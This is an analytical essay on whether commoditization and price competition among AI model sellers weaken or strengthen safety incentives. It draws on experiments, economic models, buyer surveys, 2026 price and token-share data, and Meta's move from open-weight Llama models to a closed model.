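*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyzed the choices of 338 people, recruited online and matched in pairs, who played companies in a simple race to develop a technology. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

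Unsafe development also paid more. Each player earned 1 unit per round if both chose safe development and 2 if both chose unsafe. If only one chose unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The risk grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

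These rules reward undercutting much as Bertrand competition does. The average game lasts nine rounds, and in a game of that length one unsafe choice is enough to beat an opponent who always plays safe. Even in the 90% group, that choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback.

Players chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose it less often at 90% than at 60%, but they did not. Players' willingness to take risks, measured with a separate gamble, did not predict their choices. The best predictor was the opponent's previous move. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so.

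The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had made safe choices, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to an unsafe choice, but this result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just made an unsafe choice while their opponent played safe, the estimated relationship was reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and the patterns are correlations.

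The experiment also resembles a race for a decisive prize more than a commodity market, since the 100-unit prize was much larger than what players earned along the way. The finding most relevant to commodity sellers is that people tend to match a rival's corner-cutting. Players could see that corner-cutting after every round, but companies mostly see each other's prices and release dates, so they may match a rival's speed without knowing how much safety work it skipped.

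### Harm beyond the customer

According to the safety report, many harms from AI fall on third parties, such as the victims of sexual images made without their consent, and developers have less incentive to prevent harms that are spread out, delayed or hard to trace. This is a general reason to doubt the objection that a company selling cheap, ordinary models endangers mainly its own customers, who can sue it or leave.

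Such harms are harder to stop once a model's weights have been copied. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after the first period, which limits the damage. The owner of a closed model can do that, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies. If the developer skipped a test to save money or time, any fault the test would have caught remains in every copy that others run or build on.

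Cyber misuse depends on the least careful seller. If nine of ten companies block requests for help with an attack, the attacker goes to the tenth. The victims may be customers of the other nine or people who don't use AI at all. The more alike the models are, the less capability the attacker gives up by choosing the unguarded one. The careful sellers also lose business without preventing the attack, which weakens their reason to keep paying for safeguards.

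Cheap models can also affect safety at the frontier labs by taking their revenue. If competition had halved Anthropic's prices in the first half of 2026 and customers had not used its models more, the company would have had about $5.7 billion left after serving them, less than the $9.7 billion it spent on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. Lower prices would probably increase use, so this overstates the loss. A lab in that position might cut the research that makes models more capable, which would slow the race. But safety research draws on the same money and computing power, and in Gan's model a lab whose ordinary business shrinks while the prize stays the same has more reason to hurry.

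## The case that competing sellers will supply the safety buyers want

When two models cost the same and do the same work, the one less likely to leak data or mislead the buyer's customers has an advantage. If buyers choose on that basis, commoditization could make AI safer, because sellers that can no longer stand out by capability would compete on reliability.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies the standard economics of product safety to AI. Companies have a financial reason to make products safe if customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators punish violations. Drug companies gain a lot from reaching the market early, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is because drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures than AI companies do.

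Askell and colleagues warned that AI companies might race to the bottom on safety. Their warning assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage, which commoditization might remove. But they also doubted that the usual incentives to make products safe would be enough for AI, partly because buyers would struggle to judge complex models. That problem may be smaller when the buyer is a business that could lose its own customers.

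### One provider and its competing customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by Nikita Tsoy of the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT, models a provider that sells access to its model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use the model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency suffers the reputational damage or pays the fine, and the provider loses nothing directly.

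The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model, and then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency can add safety training of its own, which helps only that agency. Finally, the agencies decide how much to sell. An agency's cost per booking, c, is

c = a + b/N^β

N is the effective amount of safety data that the provider and the agency together supply for the agency's chatbot. The term b is the cost of accidents that more data could prevent, β measures how quickly data reduces that cost, and a covers all other costs. The agency adds data until the next example would cost more than it saves.

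Competition gives the agency an extra reason to invest, because lower costs let it take customers from its rivals, which is a gain for the agency but not for the industry. Suppose there are five agencies whose services are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), and β is 1. By Tsoy's formulas, a small cut in one agency's costs is worth 3.7 times as much to that agency as to the industry. Its chatbot therefore gets about 1.9 times as much safety data as would maximize the industry's profit.

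But the chatbots would be safer with two agencies than with five, because each would get about 25% more data. With more competitors, each agency makes fewer sales, so it saves less by preventing accidents. Five agencies exceed the industry's preferred level by more than two would only because that level falls even faster as competitors are added.

The provider has the opposite problem. Suppose extra safety training would cost it $1 million and save the five agencies $1.6 million on their own training. If both sides have equal bargaining power and the agencies pay a flat subscription, the provider can raise its fees by only $0.8 million in total, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would be better off paying for it together, but each bargains with the provider separately.

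If the provider charged per token, as is usual for an API, it would recover only about $0.57 million. Per-token fees raise the cost of every booking and lose the agency sales, so each dollar of fees reduces the agency's profit by more than a dollar. The agencies make up some of the missing training themselves. The chatbots are less safe only if the provider would otherwise have done more training than the agencies choose to do.

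### More than one model to choose from

An appendix to Tsoy's paper covers the case of several providers, which is closer to a commodity market. Each agency is paired with a provider at the start, perhaps at random, and can threaten to leave for another. The threat lowers the fee but doesn't change how much anyone spends on safety, because that depends on how much a little more training would save. Threatening to switch to an open-weight model has the same effect. If agencies actually build on one, they lose the provider's safety training, and the chatbots are generally less safe.

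This extension depends on switching costs because, according to Tsoy, price competition would otherwise drive out all but one provider. It also pairs customers with providers before the providers invest in safety, so no provider can win a customer by offering a safer model. The appendix therefore suggests that cheaper access doesn't necessarily reduce safety, but it doesn't test whether competition for customers improves it.

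*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) models competition among sellers. In its example, a doctor chooses among medical AIs, each of which gives good advice but favors one drug company's products. In one version, the doctor tests all the AIs and then uses only the best one.

Suppose the companies' biases cancel out, so that the average of their interests matches the doctor's. If the doctor's chosen model gave biased advice, the companies would on average be worse off than if it gave honest advice. At least one of them would then gain by offering an honest model that the doctor would choose instead. Competition can therefore help the doctor almost as much as an unbiased model would, even though every company is biased.

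The argument depends on models having different faults, and commodity models may have the same ones. It also assumes that the doctor can measure how good each model's advice is. A follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), finds that users with different needs can benefit when providers tailor their models to each user. A commodity market may lack this benefit, because open-weight models and plain API access offer everyone the same model.

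### Who the buyers are

Demand for safety also depends on who is buying. CNAS expects governments to be the most cautious buyers, especially for military uses, because they bear more of the harm from a catastrophe than any other customer. They can also write safety requirements into contracts that private buyers then copy. But a government may want fewer safeguards for its own purposes. Anthropic and the Pentagon have been in a contract dispute over limits on military and law enforcement uses.

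Businesses also have reason to want safe models, particularly in regulated industries, where a failure could bring lawsuits or interrupt an essential service. CNAS reports that people in the industry expect businesses to become the largest source of AI revenue, and it thinks this could start a "race to the top" on reliability. However, businesses struggle to compare models. Developers publish model cards describing each model's abilities and risks, but the cards follow no common standard and are written mainly for technical readers. A cautious company may therefore buy a riskier model than it wanted, or none at all.

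CNAS expects less demand for safety from consumers, who may worry about theft of their own data but not about whether the model helps criminals attack others. When a company uses a model only internally, no outside customers can demand safety. Fewer people can misuse such a model, but outsiders also have less chance to find its faults. The main danger in Gan's model is AI that speeds up a lab's own research. This is an internal use, so customers' demand for safety may have little influence on it.

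### What buyers look for and pay for

Surveys support the claim that large companies care about more than price. Morning Consult surveyed 3,003 American managers in July for *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026). At companies with at least 5,000 employees, 78% called accuracy and quality very important in deciding whether to keep or change AI platforms. Security, privacy and data handling came second at 75%, followed by legal and compliance requirements at 73%. Only 52% said the same of total cost.

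Among the largest companies that had changed their AI setup in the past year, 48% gave security, privacy or data governance as a major reason, and 22% gave lower cost. This suggests that if models became equally accurate, many buyers would compare security before price.

But these managers mostly use "security" to mean protection for their own company. A model can keep a client's files private and still help a stranger plan a cyberattack. Morning Consult also asked managers what mattered to them, not how much more they would pay for it. Buyers may treat security as a minimum requirement, rejecting suppliers that fail it and choosing among the rest on quality or price. A supplier would then gain little by exceeding the minimum.

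Other business surveys offer similar evidence, with similar limits. EY's *Security is the top attribute that businesses look for* (2026) covers telecom and technology suppliers in general, not AI models alone. According to Forrester's *The State Of Business Buying*, 14 people typically take part in a purchase that includes generative AI features, compared with seven for other purchases. More than 60% of business buyers also pay for some form of trial, which can reveal everyday errors but is less likely to reveal rare ones. Better features attract buyers too. CFO Dive reported in May 2025 that nearly half of enterprise buyers had switched software providers to get better AI features.

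There is more evidence on what consumers would pay. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, asked 1,999 American users of AI assistants to choose between hypothetical subscriptions. Their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), people bid about as much for a label guaranteeing no data leak as the protection was worth to them, though real labels can rarely offer such a guarantee. Both experiments measured buyers' demand for protection from harm to themselves.

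Trust doesn't necessarily bring a large market share, either. Among people who ranked both assistants in Zou's survey, 59% trusted Anthropic's Claude more than ChatGPT. But 58% of all users had ChatGPT as their main assistant, and only 7% had Claude. About 76% of Claude's users placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but didn't use it. Zou attributes this difference to experience with the product, though people who already trusted Claude may also have been more likely to try it.

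Consumers also care about price. In an experiment with 1,989 Americans, Ash, Capozza and Galletta's *Demand for Conversational AI* found that making a chatbot free sharply increased interest in it, and that privacy also affected demand. Consumers can easily compare prices, but they may be unable to judge a model's reliability even after using it. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026) examines this problem.

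### Making buyers pay for harm to others

Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. In the model, firms invest in safety only because accidents cost them money. Harm to outsiders would have the same effect only if someone made the firms pay for it.

Liability could do this. In the earlier example, safeguards cost $0.10 per million tokens, were worth $0.04 to the buyer and prevented $0.50 of harm to other people. If courts made the buyer pay for more than 12% of that harm, the safeguards would be worth more than $0.10 to the buyer, who would then choose the careful seller. This assumes that the buyer can tell which seller is careful.

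It may not matter much whether the law makes the provider or its business customers pay for accidents. In Tsoy's model, moving part of the existing liability to the provider leaves safety unchanged, because the provider raises its fees to cover the cost. New liability increases safety spending if training can prevent most accidents. If it can't, the liability mainly reduces profits, and the provider and its customers may both invest less.

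In practice, it can matter a great deal whether the buyer or the seller is liable for harm. A criminal who uses AI to attack someone won't choose a safer model to avoid a lawsuit, so liability can prevent this kind of misuse only if it falls on the seller. The developer of a free open-weight model may have no customers to pass the cost on to, so it would have to pay for the harm itself or stop releasing the model.

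CNAS notes that courts still have little guidance on how to divide responsibility among the model's developer, the application company and the user. Lawsuits over consumer chatbots may settle some of this, but CNAS would prefer legislation. It also recommends agreed standards for testing, so that courts can judge whether a company was negligent.

Insurance could help buyers who can't judge a model themselves. Suppose an insurer charges a company $20,000 a year to cover accidents with an untested model and $10,000 with one that has passed an independent inspection. The company can see that the inspected model is worth up to $10,000 a year more, even if it doesn't understand the tests. The insurer has a reason to check the inspections because it pays the claims.

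The market for AI insurance is still small. CNAS reports that some major insurers are excluding AI from their general liability policies because they can't estimate the risk, and that few AI-specific policies are available. It proposes independent certification bodies to give insurers the information they need. Insurers could set premiums more easily for common accidents, which produce a record of claims, than for rare disasters.

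Liability and insurance are weakest against the largest harms. A company can't pay more than it owns, so damage worth ten times its assets costs it no more than damage equal to them. Askell and colleagues warn that some harm from AI could be too large for a company or its insurer to cover. They also argue that if AI advances in sudden leaps, customers and courts may react too late, and rules that apply before release may work better.

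## How interchangeable AI models are in practice

The arguments so far all depend on AI models becoming interchangeable. Falling prices don't prove that this is happening, although people often cite them as evidence. A product can get cheaper without becoming a commodity. If the cost of making it falls as fast as its price, the seller's margin doesn't change.

### The price of a fixed level of ability

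In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could do as well for about 0.04 cents, a roughly 725-fold drop (Tabarrok 2026, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*). The figures come from the research group Epoch AI, which looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess, and repeated the search for different dates (Roodman and Bye 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). According to the full report, the price of reaching a given score has fallen by an average of 47% a quarter since 2023 (Roodman 2026, *The plunging price of thought*).

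Other methods give slower price declines. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also measured the cost of completing a whole test, which accounts for newer models often using more tokens per answer. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 posted prices with test scores to build an index like those statisticians use for computers, which estimates how the price of equally capable models has changed across the market.

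| Measure | What it follows | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | Since 2023 | 13-fold (92%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a fixed score among the best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold (80–90%) |
| Zhu, adjusted for ability | List prices of equally capable models across the market | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 40% |
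| Zhu, same model | List price of each model already on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 7% |

The first two measures track only the best bargains, while Zhu's index also includes models that are poor value. Zhu's main estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 59%. But the last two rows show that sellers rarely cut the price of an existing model, so a customer who stayed with one saved little. Most of the savings went to customers who moved to newer models, which they would do less often if switching were expensive.

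Gundlach and colleagues estimate that competition accounts for less than half of the decline in prices. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. If the prices of closed models fell faster than those of open-weight models, they treated the difference as a sign of shrinking margins. They estimate that better algorithms had a larger effect than competition, reducing costs about threefold a year on their own.

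List prices also vary far more than one would expect for a commodity. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found prices from $0.01 to $150 per million input tokens (the tokens a customer sends to the model). Sellers at the top of that range evidently don't expect their customers to treat the cheapest model as a substitute.

### How far open-weight models lag

In spring 2026, the leading closed models were hard to tell apart on tests. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155, with overlapping margins of error. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the leading models as nearly indistinguishable.

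From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the same index. Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of three months in October 2025. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 152, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153 five months earlier.

The measurements from late 2026 cover narrower skills and give longer gaps. Epoch AI's research list, *Open-weight models*, gives a gap of about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs (September) and six to seven months for cyber capabilities (October). The UK government's AI institute had estimated four to seven months for cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). These results suggest that the gap depends on the task. They don't show that the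 overall gap has widened, because the tests differ from the general index.

Developers can also inflate their scores, deliberately or not, by training on test questions. Zhu found signs consistent with this in six of the nine benchmarks that could be checked. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models but greatly changed the estimated distances between them. This is a reason to trust gaps measured in months more than gaps measured in points, since a gap in months depends mostly on which model reached a level first.

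Models that are a few months behind aren't always much cheaper. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, compared list prices in July and found that the median leading open-weight model cost about 15% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90% less.

### The price war of 2026

In July 2026, Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot all released new models within eight days. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* compares them with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was competitive with Opus 4.8 on some tests at a fraction of the price, and SpaceX's Grok 4.5 was competitive on coding tests at less than half the price. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was due to become open-weight, though its 2.8 trillion parameters make it expensive to run. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests Moonshot published, but it beat Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5 on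 only 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*).

The American labs cut their prices too. In early September, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% since its launch, which made it cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic had announced cuts in August, according to *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). On September 22, OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna that cost its top business customers half as much as the previous ones, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which it said cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5. SpaceX had launched Grok 4.7 the day before, promoting it as good value, and lost much of its price advantage within 24 hours, according to *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026).

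These cuts reduced what customers paid. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, which draws on data from Ramp's software for managing company spending, reports that American businesses paid an average of 68 cents per million tokens in early September, 41% less than at the peak in March. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist, reports that the average fell by 21% in the month before an update in November (Kharazian, 2026). Part of the decline reflects customers choosing cheaper models, so the price of any one model fell less than the average.

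It is harder to tell what happened to margins. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) points out that the cost of renting AI chips rose in 2026 while token prices fell, and concludes that the industry's finances are getting worse. But the cost of producing a token can fall even as chip rents rise, because better software produces more tokens on the same chip. Tunguz, for example, reports that OpenAI has halved the cost of running its models. Rising rents also suggest that computing power is still scarce, so the price war probably began before supply caught up with demand.

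### Whose tokens the figures count

*A Change in AI Strategy* (Tunguz, 2026) argued in October that models may have just become a commodity. Tunguz cited the Luna cut, which he put at more than 80%, and a fall in frontier models' share of tokens from 53% in August to the mid-40s. Roytburg had reported a similar fall, but both took the figures from Ramp, so the two reports are not independent evidence.

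In Ramp's own, less dramatic account, frontier models such as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol handled 45% of tokens in early September, down from a peak of 53% in August but above the level at the start of July. Sol was new in July, so some of the August peak may have come from customers trying it out. Ramp also heard from businesses that had made cheaper models the default for their staff, which is better evidence than the drop from August that they considered those models good enough.

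The token figures cover customers who use Ramp to manage their token spending. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, this group is more tech-heavy than the company's usual sample of American businesses. The figures leave out consumers and foreign companies.

Tunguz also noted that AI spending per employee among the top 1% of spenders fell 9.7% in August, to $7,205 a month. But by October it had risen to about $10,200. Frontier models received 69.5% of spending that month, up slightly from 67.7%. If frontier models had 45% of tokens and 67.7% of spending in September, and both figures cover the same customers, frontier tokens cost on average about two and a half times as much as other tokens.

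Data from gateways, which pass requests on to many different models, show a larger shift. On Vercel's gateway for software developers, DeepSeek's share of tokens jumped from under 1% to 17% in May (Vercel, 2026). Open-weight models as a group had 11% of the gateway's tokens in April and 29% in June, but less than 4% of spending (Vercel, *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens*, 2026). Vercel later reported that in July they passed a third of tokens, at about a seventh of the price of frontier models, and that Google's share fell from 24.0% to 10.7%.

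On OpenRouter, a similar service, only about 15% of tokens went to models scoring within 10% of the best one available, according to data Tunguz compiled for the 13 weeks to late May. The data cover only the site's most popular models.

Ramp, by contrast, estimated in September that only 3.6% of American businesses used open-weight models. Both figures can be right, because Ramp counted businesses and Vercel counted tokens, and a few heavy users can produce most of the tokens. Developers also use a gateway because it makes switching easy, so its traffic probably overstates how readily other customers would switch. As late as July, cheap Chinese models had not visibly reduced the number of businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*.

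### Where the best model still earns a premium

In September, businesses paid Anthropic an average of 90 cents per million tokens and OpenAI 48 cents. Yet in October, 44.8% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Kharazian told Roytburg that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power", but that OpenAI's lower prices were eroding it. Some of the price difference may arise because Anthropic's customers choose its more expensive models, but Anthropic's revenue is also well above its serving costs, which is further evidence of pricing power.

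Whether a better model is worth its price depends on what mistakes cost. In a hypothetical example, a cheap model costs $0.10 per task and the best one costs $1. On a routine task, such as sorting customer emails, the cheap model fails 2% of the time and the best one 1%, and each failure costs $20. Including failures, the cheap model costs an average of $0.50 per task and the best one $1.20. On a difficult programming task, the cheap model might fail 40% of the time and the best one 20%, with each failure costing $50. The averages are then $20.10 and $11, so the best model costs the buyer less overall.

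Businesses seem to behave roughly this way. In May, Anthropic received 70–80% of the spending on Vercel's gateway for each of the most demanding uses, which were building applications, writing code and running back-office agents. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service's share had grown from 0.8% in June to 13.3%, but Kharazian expects much of that work to go to cheaper, faster models.

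Even the best models could do better on difficult work. In November, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that ranked highest on Epoch's index. A company with similar work still has reason to pay for a better model.

The best performance is also getting more expensive, even as any fixed level of performance gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running frontier models on tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Open-weight models offered the best value at low and medium cost, while closed models mostly had the lowest error rates. The boundary between the two groups moves quickly. Some of the cheapest models can now match the exam score that cost 30 cents a question in early 2025, so work that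 needs only that level of ability has become routine. Frontier labs can keep charging a premium only if customers keep finding harder work for their newest models.

Some of the most capable models aren't for sale to everyone. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

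These limits may work for only a few months, until a refused customer can get the same ability elsewhere. In October, Epoch AI found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 could also create working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

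### Products that customers find hard to leave

Narayanan and Kapur expect thin margins on tokens, but they think AI labs can still make good profits by selling finished products, as established software companies do. Business software has had gross margins of 75% or more for decades, partly because customers find it hard to replace.

An AI product can become hard to replace even if the model inside it is easy to swap. A company that uses the product builds up stored conversations, document collections, custom instructions and working procedures that depend on it. Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026, is an early example of what Narayanan and Kapur call a digital worker. An agent that works with every team in a company would accumulate a lot of knowledge that nobody has written down. The company would lose that knowledge if it switched to a rival's agent and couldn't transfer it.

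People can also become dependent on a product. Employees learn to use one company's agents and may lose the skill to do the work without them. Some users grow attached to a model's personality, and OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after users protested its removal. Multi-year contracts like those Anthropic offers can make switching harder still. Microsoft and Google have a further advantage because they can include AI in office software that companies already buy.

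Narayanan and Kapur recognize obstacles to each of these strategies. Much of the data that would tie customers to a lab is in systems run by other companies, such as Salesforce and SAP. Large buyers are likely to insist on being able to take their data elsewhere. Labs might also charge for results, such as a fee for each customer complaint resolved, but that would encourage the seller to close complaints without solving them and the buyer to combine several problems into one complaint.

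So far, there is little evidence of lock-in. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* found that the heaviest spenders on AI used several suppliers. Kharazian, in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, describes the cost of switching between the two labs' coding products as minimal, even though these are finished products, not just models. Ramp (2026) found signs of lock-in mainly at Google and Microsoft, which also sell other products. Some sellers already treat models as replaceable parts of a product. OpenAI has arranged to resell open-weight models, and Tunguz notes that Elon Musk has said SpaceX's Grok bot will use whichever model is best for a task.

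If Narayanan and Kapur are right, lock-in would weaken the argument that buyers will demand safer AI. A company that can't easily replace its AI agent has little power to demand better safeguards after signing up. It would have to ask for them before signing, when sellers are competing hardest for its business but it knows least about how the product will behave.

### Which expectation fits which part of the market

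The expectation that models will become a commodity fits routine work that customers buy through an API. Several sellers can do this work, customers switch between them within weeks, and the cheapest open-weight models cost a fraction of what frontier models do. The concern that price competition leaves no money for safeguards is most relevant here. But these sales make up a much smaller share of revenue than of tokens.

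Models are not yet interchangeable for the hardest tasks. Buyers still pay more for the best models, and about 1% of the businesses in Ramp's data provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses in that data. The advantage of having the best model seems to last months rather than years, so it isn't the kind of decisive prize described earlier. But a lab still gains by releasing its next model before its rivals do, and losing those few high-spending customers would be expensive.

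Finished products could become a commodity or a source of lasting profit, depending on how easily customers can move their data and workflows to another supplier. If moving them is hard, firms have a strong reason to sign customers up early.

Sales data cover only existing models, so they can't settle whether AI that automates AI research would give one lab a decisive lead.

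## Meta's open models and its turn to superintelligence

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. In July it told investors that advertising had brought in $59.4 billion of its $60.8 billion in revenue for the second quarter of 2026 (Meta, 2026). Its business should therefore be at little risk if AI models become a commodity, and for several years it gave its own models away. If having a large business outside AI makes a firm race less, the effect should be visible at Meta.

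### Why Meta gave Llama away

Meta began releasing its open-weight Llama models in February 2023. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, explained the policy in an open letter, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". His main business argument, quoted in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025), was that Meta didn't make money by selling access to models, so releasing Llama didn't hurt its revenue or its ability to pay for research, as it would for a closed provider.

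Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab could earn $5 billion a year by selling access to a model, and Meta could earn $100 million a year from the same model. If publishing the weights eliminates 80% of those sales, the lab loses $4 billion a year and Meta loses $80 million. Meta comes out ahead if outside developers' improvements cut the cost of running its own apps by more than $80 million a year.

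Zuckerberg did expect such savings. Meta had earlier published its data center designs, suppliers had standardized on them, and he wrote in the letter that this had saved Meta billions of dollars. After Meta's years of building phone apps under Apple's rules, he also didn't want to depend on a competitor's AI. Finally, he thought Meta would lose little of its lead by giving away any one model, because AI would stay so competitive that others would soon have something as good.

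The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reports a less flattering explanation from doubters, who thought Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field with a powerful free model. Both explanations fit what Meta did in 2024, since a latecomer has few sales to lose. Once Meta catches up, it would keep opening its models if it does so because it earns its money elsewhere, but would stop if it does so because it is behind.

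### When opening a model pays

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when a developer gains from openness. In the paper's setup, a developer sells access to a model, and an application company pays to adapt it, for example into a coding assistant. In the first period, the developer has no competitor and chooses a high or low fee and a level of openness, η. Openness covers everything the developer publishes that makes the model easier to adapt, such as weights, documentation and tools. In the second period, a rival arrives with a similar model at the low fee.

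The application company then compares what it would cost to build a product of quality Q on each model:

Staying: cQ² / [(1 + kα)(1 + η₂)]

Switching: cQ² / [(1 + η)(1 + η₂)]

Here c sets the general level of costs, α is how much people used the product in the first period, and k is how much the company learned about this particular model from that use. Openness in the second period is η₂, which both developers set as high as they can. If the fees are equal, the company stays when kα is at least η, meaning that its experience with the old model is worth at least as much as the published knowledge it can reuse with the new one.

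In this model, more openness always increases use, and its only drawback is that the customer may leave later. The table applies Xu and colleagues' formulas to one of their examples, in which the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5 and openness can be at most 1.5.

| Learning from use (k) | Best strategy | Fee | Openness | Customer in period two | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.5 | Leaves | 7.8 |
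| 0.21 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.36 | Stays | 8.1 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | Stays | 9.0 |

When k is 0.10, the developer could keep the customer at the high fee only by cutting openness to 0.14, which would more than halve first-period use. It does better to publish everything, charge the high fee and lose the customer. When k is 0.21, the customer is worth keeping, so the developer restricts what it publishes. When k is 0.25, a low fee attracts enough use, and so enough experience with the model, for the developer to be nearly as open as before and still keep the customer.

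In 2024, Meta had almost no fees to lose in either period, so it had no reason to withhold anything. That changed when it began selling access. Xu and colleagues cite Meta's later move to a closed model to illustrate why openness is a strategic choice, though they don't fit their own model to the company.

Two of their assumptions matter for Meta. They treat the competing models as about equally capable, so their developer never has a better model to protect. They also include only one application company. When that company and the developer merge, the merged firm chooses full openness, because its own product can't switch to a rival's model. WhatsApp can't switch away from Meta either, but Meta, unlike the merged firm, has competitors. If its best model were open, they could use it to build a personal assistant that takes Meta's users.

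### From Llama 4 to a closed model

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and critics alleged that its training data contained answers to the tests used to rank models. According to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Meta then reorganized its AI work. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data company, and made Scale's cofounder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer. It also offered researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

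In July 2025 Zuckerberg published a second letter, this time about "personal superintelligence", meaning AI beyond human ability that helps each person pursue their own goals. He warned that such systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan notes that Zuckerberg had already said on a podcast in 2024 that a big enough change in capabilities might make open release unsafe.

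By October, Mark Zuckerberg was telling analysts that he wanted Meta to be "the leading frontier AI lab". PYMNTS reported in *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as 'Superintelligence' Drive Accelerates* that Meta was building computing capacity early in case milestones arrived sooner than expected. In *Muse Wonder*, an interview with Cheeky Pint (2026), Zuckerberg recalled committing $100 billion or $200 billion at the end of the year, before he had seen the new models. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms" (Witman, 2026, *A 44-minute call and a memo*).

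The first result was Muse Spark, in April 2026. People could use it free in Meta's apps, and selected partners got early access through an API, but Meta did not release the weights.

Zuckerberg's 2025 letter offers a safety reason for keeping models closed, but it is not very convincing for Muse Spark. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which anyone could download, was nearly as capable on Epoch AI's index. Opening Muse Spark would probably have added little to what the public already had, although a general score can hide an unusually strong dangerous capability.

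The commercial reason fits the timing better. Nolan points out that an open release lets rivals copy a model, adapt it and turn it into a commodity. Meta was then preparing to sell access to a model. In July it opened its API to the public, and Zuckerberg told investors that he saw a large opportunity in selling APIs, business agents and perhaps computing power. His 2024 argument for open models had depended on Meta not selling access to them.

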